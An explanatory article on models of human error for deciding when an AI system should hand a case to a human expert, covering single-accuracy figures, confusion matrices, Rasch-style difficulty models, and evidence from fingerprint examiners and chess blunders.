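# Human prediction accuracy as a model of human error: experts whose accuracy depends on how hard the case is

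## Human error as a single accuracy figure

Hospitals, content-moderation teams and fact-checkers increasingly divide decisions between people and machines. A program screens the eye scans or flagged posts, decides some itself and passes the rest to a person. Asking a person only helps if that person does well on the cases they receive, so the system's designer needs a model of human error to predict when the person will be wrong. The simplest model describes each expert by a single number, the share of cases the expert gets right. In richer models, this share varies with the type of case, so the same radiologist can be nearly infallible on a textbook X-ray and close to guessing on a blurred one.

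A single accuracy figure is easy to measure and reason with, and in some settings it is accurate enough. But it can also lead a designer to expect that an expert will raise a system's accuracy when the expert will lower it.

### The set-up

A case, written x, is one item to decide, such as a scan, a statement or a chess position. Its ground truth, y, is the answer that researchers count as correct when they score a prediction. For a medical image, the ground truth often comes from other people's judgment. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Its ground truth is the grade that several doctors settled on after discussing each photograph. "Human accuracy" there means one doctor's agreement with a panel, which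 leaves some doubt about what such figures measure.

On each case, the person gives an answer, h, and the machine gives an answer with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the chance that its answer is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers usually correct their raw scores with a small set of labelled cases (cases whose correct answer is known). In what follows, the machine's confidence is calibrated, so it can be used as M(x), the machine's probability of being right on case x. The same probability for the person is H(x), which can't be read off directly.

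The person may also have information that the machine lacks. In the standard formulation, from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the machine receives only x, while the expert can also use side information, such as what a doctor observes with the patient in the room.

The machine can decide, the person can decide, or the person can decide after seeing the machine's advice. A system can also switch between these arrangements from case to case. Giving a case to a person instead of the machine is a handover. This is called "deferral" in the technical literature, and training a system to do it is called "learning to defer". *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) explains that the designer of a handover system controls who makes the decision, whereas in an advice system the person always decides and the designer controls what information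 they get.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) experimentally tested both automating cases and showing people the AI's prediction. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automating the right cases. If that result holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from choosing which cases to automate.

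A case should go to the human or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right about it. Mozannar and Sontag prove this when all errors are equally bad. To apply the rule, a designer compares M(x), the machine's chance of being right on case x, with H(x), the human's chance. The machine's confidence provides M(x), but H(x) has to come from a model of human error.

### One number or one table per expert

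The single-accuracy model sets H(x) = a for every case. Written out in full, it is

P(h = y | x, y) = a, for all x and y.

The single-accuracy model assumes that a radiologist with 87% accuracy has an 87% chance of being right on each scan. This is easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that the radiologist was right on 87% of last year's scans, which is an average and implies nothing about any particular scan. Under the model, no case or diagnosis is harder than another for this expert. The machine computes its answer and its confidence from x, and the expert's chance of being right is the same for every x, so neither output carries any information about whether the expert will be right. On scans where the machine is very uncertain, the expert is still right 87% of the time.

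Models usually treat the accuracy as constant over time as well. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises all existing handover methods for this, since people tire over a shift and improve with practice.

If there are more than two possible answers, the model also needs a rule for which wrong answer the expert gives. The usual rule splits the remaining probability evenly, so an expert with accuracy a choosing among K answers gives each wrong one with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1).

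The class-conditional model relaxes part of this. It goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians made mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Each expert gets a confusion matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of a true answer and a given answer. The entry φ(i, j) is the probability that the expert answers i when the truth is j:

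P(h = i | x, y = j) = φ(i, j), for all x.

With two possible answers, the table has two free numbers. In medicine these are called sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the doctor catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the doctor clears). With K possible answers, the table has K(K − 1) free numbers, so a ten-way task has 90. The single-accuracy model is the special case in which every diagonal entry equals a and all the other entries are equal.

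What the table adds is bias. A doctor who calls every doubtful scan diseased and a doctor who calls every doubtful scan healthy can have the same overall accuracy and very different tables. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example of how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2, and three annotators label one item. The first two choose category 1 and the third chooses category 2. A majority vote therefore gives category 1. But suppose the first annotator says "1" for 75% of true 1s and also for 40% of true 2s, and the second says "1" for 65% of true 1s and 30% of true 2s. The third is better, and says "2" for only 10% of true 1s and for 80% of true 2s. Multiplying through:

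- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to one, category 2 has a probability of 89%. One vote from a more careful person outweighs two votes for a rare category from people who overuse that label.

In that example the tables were known in advance. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them without any ground truth, using the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to compute each expert's table, then uses the tables to compute new probabilities for the true answers by the multiplication above. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

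In the class-conditional model, an expert's chance of error depends on the true answer but on nothing else about the case. The model gives a radiologist the same chance of missing a large, obvious tumour as a faint one behind a rib. The multiplication also assumes that experts err independently of one another once the truth is known. Passonneau and Carpenter point to an exception from a project to mark up names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

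When a confusion matrix is used to decide whether to hand a case to an expert, the expert's predicted accuracy can vary a little from case to case because it depends on the machine's probability for each answer. Suppose a radiologist catches 70% of tumours and clears 95% of healthy patients. On a scan where the machine's probability of a tumour is 60%, the radiologist's predicted accuracy is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 80%. Where that probability is 5%, the predicted accuracy is about 94%. All scans with the same machine probability get the same prediction, however different they look to a person.

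Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested the assumption that human and machine answers are independent given the true label. They used two collections of everyday photographs labelled by crowdworkers, and estimated the mutual information between the human's and the machine's answers among images with the same true label, which is zero if the assumption holds. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small, mostly easy images, it was between 0.03 and 0.04 for every machine they tried. On ImageNet-16H, where researchers had distorted the images with noise, it was about 0.12 at the lowest noise level and between 0.31 and 0.36 at the highest. The assumption therefore fitted well on easy images and less well as the images became hard for everyone. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because estimates of mutual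 information from raw counts tend to be too high when errors are scattered over many cells of a table, and the noisiest images produce the most scattered errors. A second check, using the machine's probabilities instead of its answers, showed a similar pattern.

### From one number to a threshold

Put H(x) = a into the sorting principle and almost all of it disappears. The comparison of M(x) with H(x) becomes a comparison of M(x) with a constant:

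hand over when the machine's confidence is below a.

Nothing about the person enters except the position of the threshold. If two experts have the same average, they get the same cases.

This is a form of a rule much older than learning to defer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. The model had no expert, only a fixed loss for each refusal. Let an error have a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c. Answering case x has an expected loss of 1 − M(x), the chance of an error, so the system should refuse whenever its confidence M(x) is below 1 − c. If refusing means asking an expert who is wrong with probability 1 − a on every case, as in the single-accuracy model, then refusing has a fixed expected loss of 1 − a, and the threshold 1 − c becomes a.

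The penalty for deferring can also account for the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) allows a penalty that combines the expert's errors with a fixed amount for each consultation. If the expert is 87% accurate and the fixed amount is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the threshold for deferring falls from 87% to 82%. The paper also uses this penalty to distinguish work on abstention, where it is constant, from work on deferral, where it can vary with the case and its true answer.

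If the human's error probability is the same on every case, as the single-accuracy model assumes, the best rule is to forward the cases on which the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved this for chains of programs in which a model that needs little compute passes its doubtful cases to one that needs more, and the same mathematics applies to a human at the end of the chain. A threshold can also work when the human's accuracy varies, as long as the cases on which the machine is least confident are still the ones that benefit most from forwarding. It can fail with a specialist who does well on only some kinds of case, because it may forward exactly the cases on which the specialist is worse than the machine.

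Under the single-accuracy model, a team that follows the threshold rule is right with probability max(M(x), a) on each case, where M(x) is the machine's confidence and a is the person's average accuracy. The team's overall accuracy is the average of that maximum, so it is never lower than the machine's own accuracy or a. It is higher than both when the machine's confidence is below a on some cases and above a on others. The model therefore comes close to guaranteeing complementarity, in which the person and machine together do better than either alone. This is a reason for some suspicion of the forecast, since it depends on no measurement of the person except average accuracy.

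### A thousand cases

A worked example shows what can go wrong. A clinic has 1,000 scans, and the machine's calibrated confidence is 98% on the 800 that are easy for it and 70% on the 200 that are hard. Two experts are available. Expert A finds the same 200 scans hard. Expert B is a specialist who is good at those 200 but somewhat careless with routine scans.

| Correct answers | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | All 1,000 cases |
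|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 784 (98%) | 140 (70%) | 924 (92.4%) |
| Expert A | 760 (95%) | 110 (55%) | 870 (87%) |
| Expert B | 680 (85%) | 190 (95%) | 870 (87%) |

Both experts average 87%, and the machine alone is more accurate than either. A manager who knows only the averages in the right-hand column sets a = 0.87. The machine's confidence is above 0.87 on the easy scans and below it on the hard ones, so the rule sends all 200 hard scans to the expert on duty, whichever one that is.

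The forecast is 784 correct answers from the machine and 174 from the expert (87% of 200). That is 958 correct out of 1,000, or 95.8%, which leaves 42 errors instead of the machine's 76.

With expert B, the clinic does better than the forecast. B gets 190 of the 200 hard scans right, which brings the total to 974 and accuracy to 97.4%. Expert A gets only 110 right, so the total is 784 + 110 = 894, or 89.4%. That is three percentage points below the machine alone, which means that having A read the 200 hard scans adds 30 errors.

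Applying A's average accuracy to the handed-over scans wrongly assumes that they resemble the average scan. Of the 1,000 scans, 80% are easy and 20% are hard, but the rule hands over scans because they are hard for the machine, so the expert sees no easy ones. A's 95% accuracy on easy scans, which raised the average to 87%, is therefore irrelevant to these cases. Any working handover system deliberately sends people an unrepresentative sample, and more careful selection makes the sample less representative.

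The theory in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes the corresponding correction, that uncertainty about the answer is a good reason to hand a case over only where it favours the expert. The machine is equally uncertain about the 200 scans in both versions of the clinic, but that uncertainty favours the expert only with B.

A confusion matrix would not have helped the clinic if half of the easy scans and half of the hard scans showed disease, and each expert was equally accurate on diseased and healthy patients within each group. A and B would then both have a sensitivity and specificity of 87%, so their confusion matrices would be identical and the class-conditional model would give the same 95.8% for both. A confusion matrix can capture difficulty only to the extent that the hard cases share a true answer, for instance if most of the hard scans were early-stage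 disease.

Expert accuracy of 87% means 130 errors in 1,000 cases, but the team's score depends on how many of those errors fall among the 200 hard scans. If all 130 do, the expert gets 70 of the hard scans right and the team scores 85.4%. If none do, the team scores 98.4%. The manager's 87% figure is compatible with every result in between. The forecast of 95.8% was only one value in this 13-point range, and the machine's accuracy when working alone lies well inside it.

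### When one number is enough

Pooling everything into one accuracy figure is reasonable when there is little data. Labelled human answers are expensive, particularly from doctors, and a model with one parameter needs few of them. Suppose the clinic tests expert A on 100 scans, 80 easy and 20 hard, and A gets 87 right, including 11 of the hard ones. A 95% confidence interval for A's overall accuracy runs from about 79% to 92%, but for the hard scans alone it runs from about 34% to 74%. The machine's 70% lies inside the second interval, so after 100 readings the clinic still could not be sure that A is worse than the machine on the hard scans, where it matters. Splitting the data further, by scanner or by age of patient, makes the intervals too wide to use.

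Although 100 readings are too few to tell the experts apart on average, they can be enough to tell them apart on the hard scans, if those scans are scored separately. If expert B got 19 of the 20 hard scans right, the interval for B would run from about 76% to 99% and would not overlap with A's. A better plan would be to use more of the 100 readings on hard scans.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the single-accuracy model against its rivals. In their task, the person and the machine both label every case, rather than one handing cases to the other. A formula merges their answers by multiplying the machine's calibrated probability for each label by the matching entry in the person's confusion matrix. In one example, the person mistook a distorted picture of a bear for a dog, the machine gave bear a probability of 78%, and the merged prediction was still bear, at 74%. On CIFAR-10H, the merged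 predictions had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 4.62% for the person alone and 6.10% for one of the machines alone. A version with a single accuracy figure in place of the full matrix learned quickly from few labels, but often levelled off at a higher error rate.

Like a single accuracy figure, the full confusion matrix needed few labels. The method using it beat both the person and the machine after as few as ten labelled images. A ten-way matrix has 90 free numbers, so ten labels cannot have determined it. The estimate also relied on a prior assumption, a starting matrix that the data then adjusted. That matrix had one value all along the diagonal and another everywhere else, as in a single-accuracy model. With ten labels, much of the estimated matrix was probably still that starting guess. The result therefore supports using a single accuracy figure as a starting point and revising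 it as labels accumulate.

The single-accuracy model is also true if all cases are equally hard for the expert. If they vary in difficulty but reach the expert at random, the model is wrong about each case but still correct about the total. Suppose the clinic sent 200 scans to an expert by lottery. On average, 160 would be easy and 40 hard. Expert A would get 152 of the easy scans and 22 of the hard ones right, and expert B would get 136 and 38. Both totals are 174, as the model predicts. However, the team would then score about 91.3%, which is below the machine alone, because a lottery loses the benefit of choosing which cases go to the expert. Random assignment is still useful in some situations, for example when a hospital audits its machine on a random sample or when there are too many cases for one party. But it is a weak defence of using the single figure for handover, because it holds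 only when nobody is choosing which cases to hand over.

A more useful condition depends on the expert's overall accuracy, because an expert can't make more errors on the handed-over cases than on all cases. If the expert is wrong on a share e of all cases and the system hands over a share q, the expert's error rate on the handed-over cases is at most e/q. For an expert with 99% accuracy and a fifth of the cases handed over, that is 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. This expert is right on at least 95% of the hard scans, compared with the machine's 70%, so the clinic can hand them over without knowing anything else. At 87% accuracy the bound is 65%, so the expert could do worse than the machine. The bound also loosens as the system hands over fewer cases. If it hands over only 2%, the 99% expert could be wrong on half of them. Better machines tend to hand over fewer cases, which makes an expert's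 average accuracy a weaker guarantee.

A threshold on the machine's confidence can do well even when the doctors' accuracy varies from case to case, as it did in the eye-disease study by Raghu and colleagues. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, but on about 5% of the photographs the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. A system that divided the photographs between them, using separate estimates of how likely each was to err on each photograph, had an error rate of about 3.5%, lower than that of automating everything. Raghu and colleagues also tested a simpler system that ranked the photographs only by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which amounts to treating the doctors as equally accurate on every photograph. It still made fewer errors than either the doctors or the algorithm alone, but by a smaller margin than the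 first system.

This is probably the best evidence for the simple rule, but part of the gain came from second opinions. The total number of doctors' readings stayed fixed, so when the algorithm handled half of the photographs, each of the rest got two readings instead of one. A hospital that kept to one doctor per photograph should expect a smaller gain. The rule also depended on doctors doing reasonably well on the photographs the algorithm was uncertain about, which these doctors did, at least with the extra readings. Their average error rate of 5.5% does not show this, because doctors who did worse on those photographs could have the same average.

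## Accuracy that depends on the case

Richer models of human error let H(x), the expert's chance of being right, vary from case to case, perhaps from 95% on one scan to 55% on the next. A radiologist's reading of a single scan is either right or wrong, so it can't show what that chance was. We can only estimate it by counting how many answers are right in a larger set, and different sets can give different percentages for the same scan.

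### Three meanings of H(x)

Suppose one of the clinic's hard scans shows a faint nodule behind a rib. Of the radiologists who might be on duty, 60% would find it. Expert A seldom looks closely at that spot, and would find the nodule in 10% of repeated readings if A remembered none of the earlier ones. On all the clinic's hard scans, A is right 55% of the time. So H(x) for this scan is 60% if it means the accuracy of a random expert from the pool, 10% if it means A's accuracy on repeated readings of this scan, and 55% if it means A's accuracy on similar scans.

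We write p(e, x) for the chance that expert e is right on case x when asked afresh. Averaging p(e, x) over the experts gives the pool figure, and averaging it over similar cases gives the similar-cases figure. Either average can hide a blind spot like A's.

Psychometricians, who measure ability from test answers, have long disagreed about whether the probability of a correct answer describes one person or a group of people. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) traces the history of the two views. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with an imaginary man, John, who has a 70% chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. On one view, John himself would answer correctly seven times in ten. On the other, 70% of people at John's level always get the sum right and the other 30% never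 do, so no individual's answer depends on chance.

If everyone answers once, the two views predict the same results. Telling them apart would require asking the same person the question many times and wiping their memory in between. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that inferring an individual's chance of error from the group's error rate is "little more than an article of faith". The choice between the views still affects who should give a second reading of a scan. If each doctor's answer to that scan is fixed, only a colleague's reading can help. If all the doctors are equally likely to err on it, and do so at random, a second reading by the same doctor is as useful as a colleague's.

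Asking someone the same question repeatedly is rarely practical. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch ruled this out for intelligence tests because people would recognise the questions after a few rounds. Repetition is more practical with fingerprint examiners, since one smudged print looks much like another. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger.

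In the original test, these examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching prints. When an examiner again saw a pair they had wrongly rejected, they repeated the error 30.1% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would make the same error on such a pair 19.2% of the time. If "similar cases" means all matching pairs, the estimated chance of error on that pair is only 8.8%.

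If every examiner had the same chance of error on every pair, as in the single-accuracy model, these figures would be about equal. The rise from 9% to 19% shows that some pairs are harder than others for examiners in general. The further rise to 30% comes partly from differences between examiners, because those who make many such errors account for a disproportionate share of them. Still, examiners repeated only 68 of the 226 errors retested (30%), so most of these errors were not fixed habits. They changed only 47 to correct identifications and called most of the rest inconclusive.

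The right meaning of H(x) depends on who will receive the case. If the system sends it to whoever is free, the designer should use the pool figure. If it goes to a named expert, the designer needs p(e, x) for that expert and usually has to estimate it from similar cases, which means deciding what counts as similar. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored AI models on questions drawn from 238 source documents and found a correlation in difficulty of only 0.22 between questions from the same document. People may differ from AI models here, but the result suggests that shared subject matter is a weak guide to shared difficulty.

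### Skill and difficulty on one scale

Rasch's way round the problem was to assume a simple structure for the probabilities. He gave each person an ability and each question an easiness, and assumed that multiplying the two gives the odds of a right answer. He admitted that this might seem "rather bold". Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference, and the Rasch model is usually written in that form:

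P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − d))),

where s is the person's skill and d is the difficulty of the case. When the two are equal, the person is right half the time. Each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of being right by about 2.7, and each extra unit of difficulty divides them by the same amount.

| Chance of being right | Easy case (d = −1) | Harder case (d = 1) | Hardest case (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
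| Expert with skill 1 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| Expert with skill 2 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

The extra unit of skill adds 7 percentage points on the easy case, where there is little room to improve, and 23 on each of the others.

The model also assumes that once a person's ability is known, their answer to one question tells us nothing more about their answer to another. This surprised some psychologists, because people who get one question right tend to get others right too. Rasch replied that the model predicts this pattern in a group of mixed ability, since abler people do better on every question. It predicts no correlation among people of equal ability.

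The model is useful because difficulty can be estimated without first measuring anyone's skill. For the two harder cases in the table, the chance of getting the first right and the second wrong, divided by the chance of the reverse, is exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7. The skill term cancels, so among people who get exactly one of the two right, 73% should have solved the easier case, whether they are beginners or veterans. Comparing the groups also tests the model. If the share is 73% among beginners and 40% among veterans, the two groups don't share a scale of difficulty.

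The Rasch model is the simplest model in item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who took different tests, and it also works for experts. In *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019) fitted it to the original fingerprint test, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. Examiners with nearly the same raw score, between 94% and 96%, differed substantially in estimated skill. Some had received harder pairs than others, and some had committed to an answer more often.

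### Coin flips and traps

In the table, the less skilled expert is right on only 27% of the hardest cases. If there are two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", that is worse than guessing. This problem didn't arise in the tests Rasch had in mind, where people completed number sequences or analysed figures and a blank counted as wrong. Someone who can't continue a sequence will almost always fail, whereas someone who can't read a scan still has to choose an answer and should be right about half the time. For the expert to do worse than that, something has to draw them towards the wrong answer, such as a harmless shadow that looks exactly like a tumour. We will call such a case a trap.

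Hard cases become coin flips in GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built for combining labels from online workers. It multiplies skill by easiness inside the exponential:

P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the labeller's expertise and β, always positive, is the easiness of the image. A labeller with α = 1 is right 88% of the time when β is 2, 62% when it is 0.5 and 52% when it is 0.1. Doubling the expertise raises the last figure only to 55%. As β approaches zero, everyone approaches 50%, however skilled.

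In GLAD, a labeller's accuracy can fall below 50% only if α is negative, and Whitehill and colleagues call such labellers "adversarial". They are wrong more often than right on every image, and most reliably wrong on the easiest ones. This fits someone who has misread the instructions or is deliberately answering backwards, but GLAD cannot represent a good radiologist who is fooled by one kind of shadow.

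How much a mistaken handover lowers accuracy depends on whether the expert guesses on hard cases or is misled by them. In the 1,000-case example, the machine gets 924 scans right, including 140 of the 200 hard ones. If the expert guesses on the hard scans and is right half the time, handing them over lowers the total to 884. If the hard scans mislead the expert, who is then right on 27% of them, the total falls to 838.

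The effect of second opinions also depends on the case. Suppose three readers vote and err independently. On a coin flip, where each reader is right half the time, the majority is also right half the time, so voting doesn't change accuracy. On a trap where each reader is right 27% of the time, the majority is right only 18% of the time, and adding more readers lowers that further.

Traps are also hard to detect. GLAD estimates the true labels, the labellers' expertise and the images' difficulty together, without an answer key. If nine out of ten competent labellers fall for the same trap, GLAD will probably estimate that the nine are right and rate the image as easy. Any ground truth set by a panel can have the same problem, because a trap that fools most doctors may also fool the panel.

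GLAD still worked well for its original purpose. Whitehill and colleagues asked online workers to sort 160 photographs of smiles into genuine and social ones. GLAD's labels agreed with those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD's error rate was 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices and 11.2% for a majority vote. But even the bad labellers in that simulation were right on 54% of the hard images, so it didn't test GLAD on images that labellers usually get wrong.

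### One order of difficulty for everyone

The Rasch model and GLAD (leaving aside its adversarial labellers) both rank cases from easiest to hardest in the same order for everyone. Expert A fits this well enough, because A does worse than the machine on both groups of scans, and A and the machine are both less accurate on the same group. Expert B does not fit, because B is right on 85% of the easy scans and 95% of the hard ones.

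This limits what such a model can contribute to a handover decision. If a person and a machine are on the same Rasch scale, the one with more skill is more likely to be right on every case, so handing cases to the less skilled one could never improve accuracy. A designer who starts from one shared scale has therefore ruled out any benefit from handovers before collecting data. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) makes the same point about one-dimensional models in general. It uses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI model, and it rates each question on both its difficulty for people and the AI's accuracy on it.

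A model could also let each person have particular trouble with particular cases. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, a later paper by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, who also developed GLAD, moved in this direction and criticised existing methods for being unable to model such interactions between person and case. The obstacle is the same one that stopped Rasch. As Riedl and Weidmann note, when each person answers each question once, the data can't separate a personal weakness on that question from bad luck. They can only show broader patterns, such as a weakness across many questions of one kind.

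### What else can raise the error rate

Suppose 40% of the readings of some scan are wrong. The scan may be difficult, the readers may have been trainees, they may have had only ten seconds each, or the correct answer may be disputed. A scan that trainees misread should go to a consultant, and readers who were rushed should get more time. If the answer is disputed, changing the readers won't help much, because the score depends on whose opinion was used as the ground truth.

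A case's difficulty is the part of its error rate that remains after adjusting for the skill of the people who read it and the time they had. The Rasch model adjusts for skill if the same people also read other cases, but adjusting for time requires an extra term.

Disputed answers are the most awkward of these, even in fingerprint work. Researchers can know for certain whether two prints came from the same finger, but an examiner may also answer "inconclusive", and as Ulery and colleagues point out, there is no absolute standard for when a smudged print supports a conclusion. Of the 17,121 responses in the original test, 4,907 were inconclusive. Luby and colleagues treated them as missing. Counting them as errors makes more of the pairs look difficult, and because the model adjusts for difficulty, it generally raises the estimates of the examiners' skill as well. In GLAD, the most difficult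 images are by definition "very ambiguous", so the model doesn't distinguish an image whose answer is definite but hard to find from one that has no answer.

Another approach is to ask experts which cases are hard. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) notes that forensic examiners make more errors on items they rate as difficult, and that unanswered items can make published error rates misleading. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. However, the ratings did not predict which wrongly rejected matches an examiner would reject again. Experts seem to know when they are unsure, but this is less useful on misleading cases, where they may be confident and wrong.

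### The chess study

Measuring difficulty properly requires exact answers, a record of each person's skill and available time, and many people facing the same case. Chess comes close to providing all of this. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used chess to study whether skill, time or difficulty best predicts a mistake.

The study used only chess positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these exactly by working backwards from finished games, and the resulting tables list whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. The tables give the correct result with certainty, which ordinary chess programs can't do even though they play far better than people.

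Anderson and colleagues define a blunder as a move that worsens the result the player could have forced, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, since nobody can blunder there. That gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournaments among the world's strongest players. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each player has three minutes in total.

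Their main measure of difficulty is a position's blunder potential, the fraction of its legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. Players do much better than random, but their blunder rate rises smoothly with blunder potential. The curve is roughly what we would see if a player were c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, with c about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 50%, that would give blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. At 90%, it would give about 38% and 8%.

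This formula is a Rasch model. The odds of avoiding a blunder are c, which depends on the player, multiplied by (n − b)/b, which depends on the position. Skill and difficulty can therefore be compared on one scale. The gap between the amateurs and the top players is about 1.9 log-odds units, while the gap between a blunder potential of 10% and one of 90% is about 4.4.

The blunder rates themselves show the same imbalance. Chess ratings are a good measure of skill, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available game points. Yet amateurs at every rating from 1200 to 1800 blundered less at one level of blunder potential than the highest-rated of them did at a level 20 percentage points higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 90% than players rated 1200 did at 30%.

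The amateurs' blunder rate was nearly flat until about the last ten seconds on the clock, when it climbed steeply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, presumably because they were stuck. A hospital that saw a similar pattern and looked only at reading times could wrongly tell its doctors to hurry.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict the amateurs' blunders. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

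| Information available to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

The full set of difficulty measures also counts the sound moves and blunders open to the opponent on the next turn. When the program used the full set, adding ratings and clock times did not improve its predictions. For the top players, whose clock times were unavailable, the difficulty measures alone gave 77% accuracy.

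A rating can predict who wins a game, even though it explains little about any one move, because a small advantage on each move adds up. Similarly, a baseball player's batting average explains very little of what happens in a single turn at bat.

Skill mattered more when the position was held constant. Anderson and colleagues took 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders and predicted who would blunder within each one. Predictions based on ratings alone were correct 62% of the time, compared with 54% for time alone and 63% for both together. So skill appears to be a weak predictor in the table partly because the positions varied so much.

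People were worse than the program at predicting other people's blunders. In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which they thought the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program on the same kind of question. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program's main input came from the solved tables.

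In some positions, greater skill made no difference to the blunder rate, and in a few, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues call these positions "skill-anomalous". In their examples, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so had no reason to give up the win on purpose for a later advantage. The cause is unknown. A rule of thumb that strong players have learned and weak players haven't would produce this pattern wherever the rule fails. Such positions contradict the Rasch model, in which more skill always means fewer errors. For handover, this means the most senior person available is not always the best choice.

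### Beyond chess

Some of the study's findings depend on its mix of people and positions. Difficulty predicts errors well when it varies widely and skill does not. Anderson and colleagues analysed amateurs and top players separately, which narrowed the range of skill in each group, while their positions ran from nearly safe to nearly hopeless. In a hospital where students and consultants read similar routine scans, skill might predict errors better than difficulty does. The study's players also had only three minutes for a whole game, which left little time to use skills that depend on long thought.

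Blunder potential doesn't work as a measure of difficulty in most expert work. Computing it requires already knowing the right answer, so there would be no need to consult an expert. It is also always 50% for a scan with two possible readings, one of them wrong, even though some scans are harder to read than others because of how the disease looks.

Later chess research no longer depended on solved positions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) moved from six-piece endings to whole games, with a strong chess program's evaluations as the ground truth. A neural network trained to predict from the position whether a player was about to make a serious mistake clearly beat simpler methods. For positions that hundreds of people had faced, it was also better at predicting whether a large share of them would go wrong, which is H(x) in the pool sense.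 The same paper introduced Maia, a set of models that each predict the moves of players at a particular level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with a single model that adjusts its predictions to both players' ratings. So a program can learn where people of a given strength tend to err, at least when it has millions of their decisions to learn from.

Anderson and colleagues ask whether difficulty outweighs skill in medicine, but leave the question open. The fingerprint results suggest that both matter in fingerprint examination, since examiners tended to go wrong on the same pairs and some examiners went wrong much more than others. Difficulty is harder to measure for hospital scans than for common chess positions. The most frequent positions in the chess data came up thousands of times, so the share of players who erred on them can be counted, but a scan usually gets one reading, or perhaps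 two, which is too few to calculate a meaningful share.

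## How shared difficulty makes errors coincide

A hospital can have a radiologist and a machine read the same 1,000 scans and count those that both get wrong, even if it doesn't know how hard each scan is. This count matters whenever the hospital relies on one to catch the other's mistakes. If there are only two possible answers, the radiologist and the machine agree whenever both are wrong, so the hospital gets no warning of the error. The count also limits how many errors handover can prevent, because passing a scan from one to the other doesn't help when both are wrong.

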